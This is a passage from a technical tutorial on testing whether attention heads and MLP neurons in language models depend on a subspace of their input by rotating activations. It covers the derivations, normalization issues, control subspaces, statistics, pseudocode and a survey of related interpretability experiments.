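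Dividing the subspace's contribution by the spread gives the number of standard deviations between the original score and the average rotated score. This ratio equals $\sqrt{k}$ times the cosine of the angle between $a$ and $b$. For a plane, it can't exceed 1.41 even if $a$ and $b$ match perfectly, because a random rotation often brings them nearly back into line. One input therefore can't provide strong evidence that the match in a two-dimensional subspace is unusual. In 64 dimensions, a perfect match gives a ratio of 8.

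### Normalization and the choice of center

Ablation and the average rotation may not be equivalent if the experimenter intervenes before the network normalizes the vector. Yamagiwa and colleagues describe layer normalization, a common form of this step, as subtracting the mean of the vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight, and adding a learned bias. The experimenter can merge the learned weights into the query and key matrices, but the division depends on the input.

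Suppose the network in the example divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, as many current models do. The original score becomes 3.27. Random rotations leave the divisor unchanged and give an average score of 0.82. Ablation shortens the vector, which reduces the divisor and gives a score of 1.41. The mismatch between ablation and random rotation will usually be smaller when the subspace holds less of the vector's energy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a case where setting the output of one last-layer attention head to zero shortened the residual stream by around 5 percent.

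With full layer normalization, a rotation can also change the divisor, which is the standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes the vector's component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. If the subspace overlaps with that direction, a rotation changes how much the subtraction removes, and therefore the standard deviation. The experimenter can avoid this by making the subspace orthogonal to the all-equal direction or by rotating the vector after normalization.

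Another choice is the point around which to rotate. The formulas above rotate $a$ around the origin, but activations often share a large average that is the same for most inputs. Rotating around the origin turns this shared part as well, so the score may change a lot even if the head ignores everything that distinguishes one input from another. Let $\mu$ be the average of $a$ over the dataset. If the experimenter rotates only the difference $a - \mu$ and adds $\mu$ back, the new score is

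$$s' = c + \mu \cdot b + \big(Q(a - \mu)\big) \cdot b.$$

The average rotated score is now the score under mean ablation, where $\mu$ replaces $a$, and the spread is $|a - \mu||b|/\sqrt{k}$. If $\mu$ were $(1.5, 0)$ in the example, rotated scores would average 3.25 with a spread of only 0.53, so most of the dependence seen before would have come from the shared average $\mu$. The drawback of this version is that it no longer preserves the length of $a$.

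The same question arises with subspaces from principal component analysis. Guda subtracts the average over prompts before finding the directions in which prompts differ most, but then projects the uncentered vectors onto those directions. The projection therefore includes any part of the average that lies along them, and a rotation around the origin would rotate that part too.

### Sensitivity is different from contribution

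Suppose the read vector in the example is $(0, 1.5, 1, 0)$ instead. Its part in the subspace has the same length as before but is now at right angles to $a$, so the subspace contributes nothing to the score, which is 1 both before and after ablation. But rotating $a$ by +90 degrees raises the score to 4, and rotating it by −90 degrees lowers it to −2.

| Read vector | No rotation | +60° | +90° | 180° | −90° | Ablation | Spread |
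|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2.12 |
| (0, 1.5, 1, 0) | 1 | 3.6 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2.12 |

The subspace's contribution is $a \cdot b$, the amount its current content adds to the score on one input. The component's sensitivity is how much the score would change if that content pointed in a different direction. Ablation measures the contribution, and the spread under random rotation measures the sensitivity. The two read vectors in the table have the same sensitivity, but their contributions are 3 and 0.

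A component can read from a subspace even when the subspace contributes zero to its score. Early in a line, for example, the character count may add close to zero to a boundary head's score. Ablating the count would then barely change the score, but rotating the count could bring it closer to the count for a late position and raise the score. A contribution can also be negative, when a head's read vector points away from the content and suppresses attention, and in that case ablation raises the score.

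The distinction also matters when researchers interpret an ablation that had no effect. Sharma and colleagues could decode the nesting depth of brackets from their transformers with a correlation of 0.67, yet removing the depth directions from the stream didn't reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. The models therefore didn't need the depth content to answer correctly, but some $b$ may still have been nonzero in those directions. The contributions may have been small on the test inputs, canceled out between components, or changed scores without changing any answers.

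Conversely, a large spread doesn't show that the subspace matters on ordinary inputs. Natural activations may always be perpendicular to $b$, as in the second row of the table, and then the scores of 4 and −2 never occur outside the experiment. To claim that a head uses a subspace on a certain kind of text, an experimenter needs to report the contribution on that text as well as the spread. The average contribution isn't enough, because a subspace that adds 3 on half of the inputs and subtracts 3 on the other half averages zero.

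The spread also depends on $|a|$, so it can be large just because the input has a lot of energy in the subspace. A random subspace of the same rank is therefore a weak control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this problem in the control for its ablation experiment. In a 5,120-dimensional stream, a random subspace of rank $k$ holds about $k/5120$ of the vector's energy, or 0.2 percent for ten directions, while the subspace under study held much more. The comparison couldn't separate the effect of those particular directions from the effect of any directions the model uses heavily. A rotation test needs a control that matches both $|a|$ and the rank.

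Dividing the spread by $|a|/\sqrt{k}$ leaves $|b|$, which depends only on the head's weights and on the other token. One can go a step further and leave out the other token too. Under random rotations, the mean squared distance that the query moves from its ablated value is

$$\frac{|a|^2}{k}\,\lVert W_Q U \rVert_F^2,$$

where the last factor is the sum of the squared entries of $W_Q U$. The weights-only measure in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* is similar, apart from a rescaling of the query weights' columns. A head with a high value can still have a small $|b|$ if its query moves at right angles to the other token's key.

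### Other kinds of rotation

Some rotations resemble a within-subspace rotation but test something else, such as those that move content from the subspace into the complement. Rotating the earlier example $x = (2, 0, 1, 1)$ by 90 degrees in the plane of the first and third coordinates gives $(-1, 0, 2, 1)$. The vector's length is unchanged, but its energy in the subspace falls from 4 to 1, and the content that left the subspace is now in the third coordinate.

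Rotating content out of the subspace can produce a false positive. A component with the read vector $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ reads nothing from the subspace, and every rotation within the subspace leaves its score at 1. The rotation into the complement doubles its score to 2 because it moves new content into a direction that the component does read. With the original read vector, $(1.5, 0, 1, 0)$, the score falls from 4 to 0.5, but that change combines the loss of the old content with the effects of its replacement, both inside and outside the subspace. Moving the content into directions that the component doesn't read would in principle avoid this problem, but those directions usually hold content of their own, and the rotation would carry some of it into the subspace.

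A random rotation of the whole space is even less informative about a particular subspace. By the same argument as before, the score then averages 0 and has a variance of $|x|^2|My|^2/d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the stream. This variance depends on the two vectors only through their lengths. In the example the spread is 2.21, and it would be the same for the read vector $(0, 0, 1.5, 1)$, which has the same length but no content in the subspace.

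Whole-space rotations are more useful for testing whether a network has any preferred directions. Guda notes that the residual stream has no rotational preference before training, and that training gives some coordinate axes unusual statistics. Xu and Fang prove a related result for attention. If inputs are distributed evenly in all directions, and some further assumptions about the input sequence hold, the average input that a head forms over a very long context points along the read vector, so the weights and the current query determine its direction. If the inputs vary more in some directions than others, their covariance also affects that direction. It then makes sense to ask which subspaces the data favors as well as which ones the weights favor.

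The remaining case is rotating both vectors. This leaves a plain dot product unchanged, and Yamagiwa and colleagues prove the same for their projection kernel. An attention score has a matrix between its inputs, however, so rotating both gives

$$s' = (Rx)^\top M (Ry) = x^\top (R^\top M R)\, y.$$

Rotating both inputs leaves the score unchanged for every pair only if $R^\top M R = M$. In the example, suppose that $y = (1, 0, 1, 0)$ and that $M$ multiplies the four coordinates by 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, which gives the original read vector. Rotating both $x$ and $y$ by 90 degrees in the first two coordinates leaves the score at 4, because $M$ treats those coordinates equally. If the second factor is 0.5 instead of 1.5, the read vector and the original score stay the same, but rotating both inputs lowers the score to 2. Rotating $x$ alone gives a score of 1 in both cases. Rotating both inputs therefore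 tests for a symmetry of $M$, and the score can stay the same even when the head depends heavily on the subspace.

Such symmetries can arise when a task depends only on which tokens match, not on which ones appear. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analyzed simplified transformers that learn tasks of this kind, such as finding an earlier copy of the current token and repeating what came after it. In their setup, token embeddings are orthonormal, so consistently relabeling the tokens acts on the embeddings as an orthogonal map. They prove that suitable relabelings leave every attention score unchanged when the query-key matrices have a certain structure, and that the average training gradient preserves this structure. A head in such a model may depend entirely on token identity, but applying one of these maps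 to both of its inputs would not change its scores.

For a subspace of three or more dimensions, the score is unchanged under every double rotation only if $M$ multiplies all directions in the subspace by the same number and doesn't mix them with the complement. Trained weights are unlikely to satisfy this exactly, so in most experiments rotating both inputs will change the score. The size of the change depends on how far $M$ departs from this pattern, and it is hard to interpret.

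### MLP neurons

Attention and MLP layers both begin with a linear map of the normalized stream vector, usually with a bias added. For an MLP neuron, the result of this first step is

$$z = w \cdot x + \beta,$$

where $w$ is the neuron's read vector and $\beta$ its bias. The derivation applies to $z$ without changes, with $b = U^\top w$ and with $\beta$ included in $c$. Because $w$ is fixed, an experimenter who knows the neuron's weights and $|a|$ can calculate the spread of $z$ without performing a single rotation.

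The derivation holds only before the nonlinearity. After it, the average output over random rotations can differ from the output under ablation. Suppose a neuron has the original read vector, $(1.5, 0, 1, 0)$, no bias, and a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Its output is 4 before the rotation, and a half turn gives 0 instead of −2. Ablation gives 1, but the average over random rotations is about 1.51, because the ReLU removes the negative values that would have lowered the average. The difference depends on where $c$ lies relative to the ReLU's cutoff.

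For small rotations, one could approximate the nonlinearity by its slope at the original input. Kamath and colleagues warn that explanations that trace effects through MLP layers in a similar way may be highly specific to the prompt. The approximation is worse for random rotations, which are usually large. Many recent models also use gated MLPs, which apply two linear maps to the same input, pass one result through a nonlinearity, and multiply it by the other. Rotating the vector changes both factors, so the product wouldn't be linear in $x$ even without the nonlinearity. For a gated neuron, the experimenter can apply the derivation to each linear map separately, but has to measure the effect on the neuron's output directly.

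## Running the test with controls

An experimenter can predict any rotation's effect on a raw query-key product from the saved vectors and the head's weights, using the quantities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Running the rotation through the network is still worthwhile because it also gives attention weights and outputs, and a gap between measured and predicted scores exposes coding errors. The test also needs controls, because neither the formula nor the measurement is enough to judge whether a given change is large.

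### The procedure

The experimenter divides the documents into a fitting set and a test set, then runs the model on the fitting set and saves the vectors that enter the component. These vectors supply the subspace and the average around which to rotate. The rotations themselves use the test set:

```
# fitting documents
X  = inputs to the head, one row per chosen token
mu = average row of X
U  = basis of the subspace (d rows, k orthonormal columns)

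# test documents
for S in [U, control_1, ..., control_99]:
    for draw in 1..20:
        V = haar(k)
        for theta in [-180, -165, ..., 180]:
            Q = V * turn(theta) * transpose(V)
            for prompt in test_prompts:
                x     = the head's input at the chosen token
                a     = transpose(S) * (x - mu)
                x_new = x + S * (Q*a - a)
                feed x_new to this head's query only
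                record the score

haar(k):
    G    = k-by-k matrix of independent standard normal numbers
    Q, T = qr(G)
    multiply each column j of Q by the sign of T[j,j]
    if det(Q) < 0: flip the sign of Q's first column
    return Q
```

The function `haar` draws a uniformly random rotation using the QR decomposition, which factors a matrix into an orthogonal matrix and an upper-triangular one. The factors are unique only up to signs, and software sets the signs by a fixed rule, which biases the result. With LAPACK, for example, the top-left entry of the orthogonal factor always comes out negative, so a vector along the first axis would always turn by more than 90 degrees. Setting the signs so that the diagonal of the triangular factor is positive removes this bias. Half of the orthogonal matrices then contain a reflection, and flipping the sign of one column turns those into rotations.

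Setting $Q = V$ applies a completely random rotation. To turn every vector by the same angle, the code splits the subspace into $k/2$ planes at right angles to each other, oriented by $V$, and `turn(theta)` rotates each plane by `theta`. The six-dimensional character-count subspace would split into three planes. If $k$ is odd, one direction stays fixed and most vectors turn by somewhat less than `theta`. Within a draw, all prompts get the same rotation.

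### Reaching only one input

The residual stream feeds every head in a layer, so rotating it would test all of them at once. To test one head, the experimenter should compute that head's query from a rotated copy of the stream vector and use the original for everything else. Keys need more care because several heads share one key in many models. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) edits the keys of selected heads in a Qwen model with shared keys. It gives each selected head its own edited version, so the other heads' attention stays the same.

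In experiments that generate text, how often the rotation is applied also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, rotating a single state improved accuracy, but applying the full rotation at every generated token cut accuracy to 6 percent in both models. A rotation test avoids this complication if the experimenter rotates once and records the head's score in the same forward pass.

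The vectors used for fitting should come from the same stage of processing as the vectors to rotate. A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, then generates its answer token by token. In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a 48-dimensional subspace to vectors from each stage and removed each subspace during generation. Removing the generation subspace lowered average accuracy on seven tasks by 19.5 percentage points, while removing the prompt subspace changed it by 0.2 points, about as little as removing a random subspace.

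### Normalization, the average and position encoding

The rotation is safest after the normalization step and before the query matrix, where no later rescaling can interfere. But normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, called the gain, which changes most directions. For example, gains of 2 and 1 turn the direction (1, 1) into (2, 1), a change of 18 degrees. A basis fitted to the raw stream would then span the wrong subspace.

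One remedy is to fit the basis to vectors that already include the gain. The other is to fold the gain into the head's weights by multiplying each column of the query matrix by the gain for that coordinate. The experimenter then rotates the normalized vector before multiplying it by the new matrix. If the normalization adds a learned bias, the experimenter multiplies the bias by the original query matrix and adds the result to the query. The rest of the normalization only divides the vector by a number, which doesn't change its direction, so a basis fitted to the raw stream stays valid.

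If the model uses full layer normalization, the subspace should be orthogonal to the direction whose entries are all equal, even if the rotation is applied after the normalization. Otherwise, the rotated vector may be one that the normalization could never produce. To make the subspace orthogonal to that direction, the experimenter subtracts the mean of each column of $U$ from that column, then makes the columns orthonormal again. Models that only divide by the root mean square don't need this step.

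The pseudocode rotates around the average activation, `mu`. This suits a claim like the one about boundary head 0, which concerns how the character count differs between tokens. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) similarly uses mean ablation instead of zero ablation. Setting `mu` to zero gives a rotation around the origin. If the two versions give different results, a paper should report both.

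In a model with rotary position embeddings, the rotation test should rotate the residual stream, before the query matrix, so that it can use the same basis at every token. After the model applies its position encoding, a given residual stream direction corresponds to a different query direction at each token.

### What each control excludes

The score can drop after a rotation for several reasons other than the one being tested, and no single control rules out all of them.

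| Control | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Random subspace of the same rank | Rotating any $k$ dimensions would change the score as much |
| Subspace with the same energy | The rotation simply moved a longer part of the vector |
| Rotation inside the complement | The head is equally sensitive to everything in its input |
| Another head with the same rotated input | Any head in the layer would react to this rotation |
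| Compensating rotation of the head's weights | The code changed something other than the intended input |

In the previous section's example, the input was $x = (2, 0, 1, 1)$, the read vector was $My = (1.5, 0, 1, 0)$, and the subspace was the first two coordinates. The complement control rotates the last two coordinates instead. Rotating them by 90 degrees turns (1, 1) into (−1, 1) and lowers the score from 4 to 2. Over random rotations of these two coordinates, the score's spread is 1.0, compared with 2.12 for the chosen subspace.

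The spread is about twice as large for the chosen subspace, partly because that subspace holds more of the input, with a length of 2 against 1.41 for the complement. Dividing each spread by the length rotated gives 1.06 and 0.71, so the head is about one and a half times as sensitive to the chosen subspace as to the complement. In a real network, the complement has thousands of dimensions and holds most of the vector, so the experimenter should rotate only within a small part of it.

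For example, a second head with the read vector (0, 0, 1, 0) can serve as a control because its score stays at 1 when the first two coordinates rotate. But the choice of control head can bias the comparison. If an experimenter picked a head because its score didn't change in a trial run, the control would succeed automatically.

*ObserverBench* (2026) avoids this by matching control heads on their attention pattern and the size of their output, but not on the effect of ablating them. It starts from 784 attention heads, ablates the 32 most promising ones individually on one set of prompts, and selects eight. Each of the eight gets a control head from the same layer and the same key-sharing group, and the comparison uses 256 new prompts. For boundary head 0, some neighbors may also be boundary heads, so a reaction from one of them wouldn't refute the claim, but a reaction from every head in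 the layer would show that the effect isn't specific.

The compensating rotation checks the code. After rotating the input with $R$, the experimenter replaces the query matrix $W_Q$ with $W_Q R^\top$. Because $R^\top R$ is the identity, the two changes cancel:

$$W_Q R^\top (R x) = W_Q x.$$

In the example, rotating the input by 90 degrees in the first two coordinates gives (0, 2, 1, 1) and a score of 1. Rotating the read vector the same way gives (0, 1.5, 1, 0), and the score returns to 4. For a rotation around the average $\mu$, the experimenter also adds the constant $W_Q(I - R^\top)\mu$ to the query. The score has to return to its original value, apart from rounding. It won't if the matrix isn't orthogonal, if the code also rotated the keys, or if the rotation never reached the head. The check can't detect a badly chosen subspace, since any orthonormal basis would pass.

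Errors of this sort are easy to miss because the arrays still have the right shape. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, rebuilt each head's output from the captured attention weights and values and compared it with what the model passed on. In one small model, the relative error was about 0.0002 when the layout was correct. When they deliberately reversed the order of the heads or left out a transpose, the error rose to between 1.39 and 1.50.

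A test that finds no effect also needs a positive control, an intervention that is certain to have an effect if the setup works. For a rotation test, the experimenter can rotate within the head's strongest singular channels. Riemenschneider and Frank used a positive control in a study of small transformers that did the same arithmetic in two made-up languages with separate vocabularies. They removed the eight-dimensional subspace that held the answers in one language and tested the model in the other, where accuracy fell by 0.989. As the positive control, they removed the tested language's own subspace.

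Riemenschneider and Frank also removed the answer subspace of a separately trained model, which lowered accuracy by only 0.001. They intended this to rule out the possibility that removing the answer subspace of any model that solves the task would have the same effect. But they measured an overlap of 0.216 between the answer subspaces of separate models and 0.211 between random subspaces, so this control was probably little different from removing a random subspace.

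### Matching the energy

Shao and colleagues prove that a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space holds, on average, exactly $k/d$ of a vector's energy. In 4,096 dimensions, a random six-dimensional subspace holds about 0.15 percent on average. If the chosen subspace holds 10 percent, it has 68 times as much energy, and the part of the vector that rotates is about 8 times as long. A head equally sensitive to both subspaces would therefore show a spread about 8 times as large for the chosen one.

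*ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering language models by rotating their activations within planes, has the same limit. The rotation only redirects content already in the plane, so it has little effect on tokens with a weak projection, and the method offers an optional extra push for them. An ablation experiment can make up for low energy by subtracting more than the subspace contains. But a rotation can move a vector by at most twice the length of the part that rotates, so the control subspace itself has to hold more energy.

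One way to build such a subspace is to blend strong and weak directions. The experimenter runs PCA on the activations in the complement, picks $k$ directions with high variance and $k$ with low variance, and pairs them up at random. Each pair $p_i$, $r_i$ gives one control direction, $\cos\varphi\, p_i + \sin\varphi\, r_i$. Because principal components are uncorrelated, the energy of the blend around the average is

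$$E = \cos^2\!\varphi\; E_{\text{high}} + \sin^2\!\varphi\; E_{\text{low}}.$$

If the strong directions hold 15 percent of the energy and the weak ones 1 percent, an angle of about 37 degrees gives the required 10 percent. Varying the directions and their pairings produces as many control subspaces as the test needs, all with the same rank and average energy as the chosen subspace.

If the chosen subspace already consists of the strongest principal directions, no other subspace of the same rank can match its variance, but a larger control subspace can. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) used a larger control for a plane that encodes viewing direction in an image generator, and needed six of the strongest remaining directions to match the variance of the plane's two. To compare subspaces of different rank fairly, the experimenter divides the spread by the length of the rotated component.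 The result equals $|b|/\sqrt{k}$, the head's typical sensitivity to a single direction in the subspace.

Shao and colleagues compared two versions of energy matching in an ablation experiment on Llama 2 7B. One kept the rank of the control subspace and scaled up the amount subtracted. The other removed more directions, with 1,843 needed to match complete removal of the chosen subspace. Completely removing the chosen subspace lowered accuracy on a test of common-sense questions from 51.7 to 21.7 percent, while the two controls gave 47.8 and 54.0 percent.

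At 1.5 times complete removal, the first control also fell sharply, to 24.0 percent, probably because it had subtracted far more than the directions contained. The second control stayed at 50.9 percent, but it used 2,705 directions at every strength above 1. It had presumably run out of directions to add, so the energies may no longer have matched. The evidence is therefore strongest at complete removal and below.

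A control that matches the energy of the selected directions on the fitting data may not match it on new data, so the experimenter should measure the energy again on the test set. *Context or Knowledge* (2026), which studies how language models report where their answers came from, reports this measurement for each control. In its Qwen model, the matched control captured more energy on held-out data than the selected directions did, yet transferring the control's content from one input to another changed only 2.6 percent of the model's reports. A control that has less effect despite capturing more energy is better evidence than one that matches exactly.

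Matched controls can also have substantial effects. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), one intervention changed a model's choice in 94 percent of cases, while the strongest control of the same length did so in 33 percent. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, pushed activations in two small models along a direction that separates English from Chinese. At one layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, the output to English prompts became 99.4 percent Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for random pushes of equal length. In the late layers of Llama 3.2 1B, however, random pushes also shifted the language somewhat, so a control run in one layer or model can't replace a control in another.

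Random controls can also be too weak a comparison if the chosen subspace contains unusually strong features. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ablated features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned in writing first. This affected the answer more than ablating random sets of other features, which had almost no effect even when the researchers matched the size of the change. But ablating the same number of the most active features had a slightly larger effect than ablating the shared ones. Ding's experiment includes the two strongest remaining directions as a control for this reason.

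Even a carefully designed control can leave several explanations open, as an experiment by Basavaraj and Kumar shows. They trained small language models in which each attention head could learn to remove the part of its output that pointed along the current token's own value vector. This lowered the loss slightly, by 0.0029 nats (a unit of log probability), while letting heads remove a random direction didn't. But the random direction was the same at every token, whereas the value vector changed, and the removed parts also differed in size. Either difference could explain the benefit. Similarly, if the chosen subspace in a rotation test varies with the prompt, the control subspace should vary too.

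### Prompts, draws and angles

Tokens from the same prompt have much in common, so they aren't independent measurements. Suppose an experiment covers 200 prompts with 50 tokens each, and the effects on two tokens from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The 10,000 tokens then carry about as much information as 392 independent ones, and treating them as independent would make the standard error five times too small. The simplest solution is to average the effect within each prompt and treat each prompt as one measurement.

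Sometimes even individual prompts are too fine a unit to count as independent samples. One of Guda's prompt sets has 224 prompts, but they consist of 14 questions, each worded 16 ways. For judging how well a result generalizes to new questions, the sample size is therefore 14.

To compare the chosen subspace with a control, one subtracts the control's effect from the subspace's effect for each prompt. Shao and colleagues test such differences by flipping their signs at random many times and taking the average each time. If the two interventions were equally effective, the observed average would be typical of the averages from the random flips.

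This test measures how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. It doesn't measure how much the result depends on the choice of control subspace, for which the experimenter needs many of them. With 99 control subspaces, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{1 + 99},$$

where $m$ is the number of controls with an effect at least as large as that of the chosen subspace. The smallest possible value is 0.01, when no control reaches it. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) ranks groups of attention heads among 20 random groups with the same number of heads in each layer, and repeats the comparison with 250 for two of them. This lowers the smallest possible p-value from 0.048 to 0.004.

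Assuming that the control effects follow a normal curve can give a much smaller p-value than ranking the chosen direction among the controls. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), removing a chosen direction had an effect of 15.22 percentage points. Twenty random directions, with the removed energy matched at every token, had an average effect of −1.88 points, with a standard deviation of 3.56. The chosen direction's effect is 4.8 standard deviations above that average, which gives a p-value below 0.0001 on the normal curve. Ranking alone gives a p-value only just under 0.05, and 20 draws are too few to check whether the curve is accurate that far from its center.

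Repeating other parts of the experiment doesn't show how much results vary between random subspaces. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used three training runs with one random subspace, and acknowledges that these runs show only the variation in training. Similarly, a thousand rotations within one control subspace still count as one control. *DV-Lens* (2026), which edits the weights of language models, found a success rate of 30.82 percent for its edits and 3.13 percent for random edits of the same size. It notes that it made only one random draw per comparison, so it has no measure of how much the difference would vary across repeated controls.

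If the experimenter compares many heads, it is worth checking whether their effects are stable enough to rank. One way is to measure each head's effect separately on two halves of the prompts and correlate the two lists, which gives the split-half reliability. Basavaraj and Kumar call an effect reliable if this correlation is at least 0.6 and unresolvable if it is below 0.3. For the effect of editing single heads, they found a reliability of 0.80 in GPT-2 but 0.42 in Pythia-160M. A measure of the heads' geometry had a reliability above 0.99 in both models. Because the effects in Pythia-160M are less reliable, a weak correlation between geometry and effect there could reflect noise.

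Finding no effect is informative only if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect one. Basavaraj and Kumar estimate the smallest effect they could usually detect as $2.9\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and $n$ is their number. For a rotation test on 100 prompts with a standard deviation of 2, this is 0.58. If the rotation typically changes a head's score by 0.3, the test could easily miss the change, so a null result wouldn't show that the head ignores the subspace.

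Text length also matters. Basavaraj and Kumar measured how closely a head's output pointed along the current token's own value vector, and how much of this match remained after subtracting the match with earlier tokens' values. In GPT-2, the remaining share was 24 percent on texts of 64 tokens and 41 percent on texts of 1,024. Results from texts of different lengths may therefore not be comparable.

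Finally, a paper should report the whole curve of scores against angles. With the rotations in the pseudocode, the average raw score at angle $\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[s'(\theta)] = c + (a \cdot b)\cos\theta,$$

with $c$ now including the contribution of the average $\mu$. The curve passes through the ablated score at 90 degrees. A turn of 15 degrees removes only 3 percent of the subspace's contribution, and a turn of 180 degrees lowers the score by twice the contribution. An experimenter who reported a single angle could make the same head look indifferent or highly dependent. If the measured average doesn't follow a cosine for a raw score, the code probably has an error. Attention weights and outputs can deviate from it, since they aren't linear in the input.

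The curve should show the spread at each angle as well as the average. For the read vector (0, 1.5, 1, 0) from the earlier table, the average over turns in both directions is 1 at every angle, so the average alone would hide the head's sensitivity.

### A checklist for judging someone else's test

- The claim names the component, the input, the subspace, the kind of text and the score, and the researchers fixed all of these before looking at the test data.
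- The researchers fitted the subspace, and chose the head and the rank, on documents that don't appear in the test.
- The rotation reached one input of one component. A compensating rotation of the weights restored the score. If it didn't, the other numbers mean little.
- The basis comes from the same stage of processing as the rotated vectors, and from the same side of the normalization gain.
- There are many control subspaces from the same layer, and the paper gives the length of the rotated part for each, measured on the test data. With these lengths, a reader can correct for unequal energy by dividing.
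- At least one control uses strong directions, not just random ones.
- Other heads received the same rotated input, and the researchers didn't choose them for their lack of response.
- A claim of no effect comes with a positive control and an estimate of the smallest detectable effect.
- The sample size counts prompts, or groups of similar prompts, and the p-value is no smaller than the number of control subspaces allows.
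- The paper shows the average and the spread of the raw score at every angle, along with the length of the texts.

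## What rotation experiments on trained networks have found

No published experiment appears to use exactly the design described so far, in which the experimenter rotates one input of an attention head (or of another component that compares two vectors) within a chosen subspace and reports how the match score changes. The design has no standard name, so an example in the appendix of a paper about something else would be easy to miss. Some researchers come close by changing one input to an attention score, but they delete content instead of rotating it. Others rotate activations, but the change reaches every later component at once, and they measure the network's output, not the match score.

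### Experiments on one side of an attention score

The bracket experiment by Sharma and colleagues is probably the closest to a rotation test. They removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys of a head and recalculated its attention. Attention to the correct opening bracket dropped by 0.78 when they removed eight directions, 0.82 with 16, and 0.89 with 32. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also lowered the attention strongly, which suggests that the attention score depends on these directions in both. The larger removals are harder to interpret because 32 directions can hold a large part of a query.

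*Copy Suppression* (2023) reports an experiment on a single head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of tokens that earlier layers predict and that already appear in the text. For the tokens the head attended to most, the experiment kept only the part of each token's key-side input that lay along a single direction, meant to represent the token's identity. If the head read nothing else, its attention to these tokens would have stayed the same. Instead, it fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. With a better estimate of the direction, taken from a run in which tokens could attend only to themselves and the start of the text, the median fall was 0.06. Token identity therefore seems to account for much of what the head reads on the key side, but not all.

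Separating the two sides of a score is harder when both have changed. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injects concepts into a model's activations, which alters a head's query $q$ and its keys $K$ together. Leaving out the usual scaling, the change in the scores is

$$\Delta s = \Delta K\,(q + \Delta q) + K\,\Delta q.$$

The researchers subtracted these two terms one at a time and measured the KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another) between the old and new attention weights. Over the full context, removing the key term changed the attention 3 to 7 times as much as removing the query term. But the key term includes $\Delta K\,\Delta q$, which exists only because both sides changed, so the ratio depends partly on how one splits the formula. A rotation test avoids this problem because it changes only one of the two inputs.

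*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* also applied its weights-only measure to the value matrices. The heads aligned with the subspace containing the answer token were mainly in later layers. The measure could help in choosing heads to test.

### Random rotations during text generation

The most extensive rotation experiments are in Guda's single-author preprint. They cover ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families.

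A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final stream vector with a vector for that token. Guda starts from the vector of the token that the model is about to predict and splits the stream into four parts at right angles to each other:

- P is the part along the predicted token's vector.
- D is the part of the remainder along the directions in which the prompts differ most, found with PCA.
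- S is the part along the next set of such directions, after removing P and D.
- F is everything else, which is more than 99 percent of the dimensions.

The models continued 80 story openings, such as "The grief hit her suddenly in the middle of the grocery store," for 64 tokens each. At a layer about 70 percent of the way through the network, Guda applied a fixed random (Haar) rotation within one subspace, either D (12 dimensions) or S (16 dimensions), at every generated token. Guda then compared the result with the same model's normal continuation. Because the models always chose the most likely token, any difference came from the rotation.

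The output first changed at token 1.17 on average when Guda rotated D and at token 5.63 when Guda rotated S, where token 0 is the first generated token. Rotating D changed the first token in 64 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for S. The average for D came earlier in all ten models, by a mean of 4.46 tokens (95 percent confidence interval 2.32 to 6.60). The gap varied a lot because the average for S ranged from 1.96 in Mixtral to 12.18 in Llama 70B. In the largest GPT-OSS model, rotating S changed the first token more often than rotating D, even though the average for S came later.

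The kind of change also differed. In one example, Llama 8B received an unfinished sentence about consciousness as an emergent property, which it normally completes. After a rotation of D, it instead told the user that the question seemed incomplete. After a rotation of S, it produced its normal sentence word for word, then carried on with a passage about the "hard problem" of consciousness. Guda sorted the outputs into four categories:

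| Rotated subspace | Dimensions | Same response | Same kind, new content | Different kind of response | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 1.7% | 49.9% | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| S | 16 | 10.1% | 77.1% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Strongest directions in F | 33–51 | 12.2% | 72.3% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Directions in F that change from token to token | 64 (10 in Mistral 7B) | 0.0% | 5.4% | 2.2% | 92.3% |
| Random | 12 | 67.2% | 29.2% | 1.5% | 2.1% |

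These percentages exclude unclassified outputs. For D, the table covers 577 of the 800 outputs. When all outputs are counted, responses of a different kind make up 30.5 percent for D, still far above the 1.4 percent for the random subspace. Classifying the outputs takes some judgment, and a blind check of 15 agreed with the original labels on 14.

The random subspace is the main control. In every model, rotating D or S changed the output much earlier than rotating the random subspace did (standardized differences of 2.06 and 1.41). But rotating the random subspace still noticeably changed the response in about a third of cases. Guda suggests that a random subspace sometimes overlaps with directions that matter, and treats it as a weaker treatment rather than a baseline with no effect.

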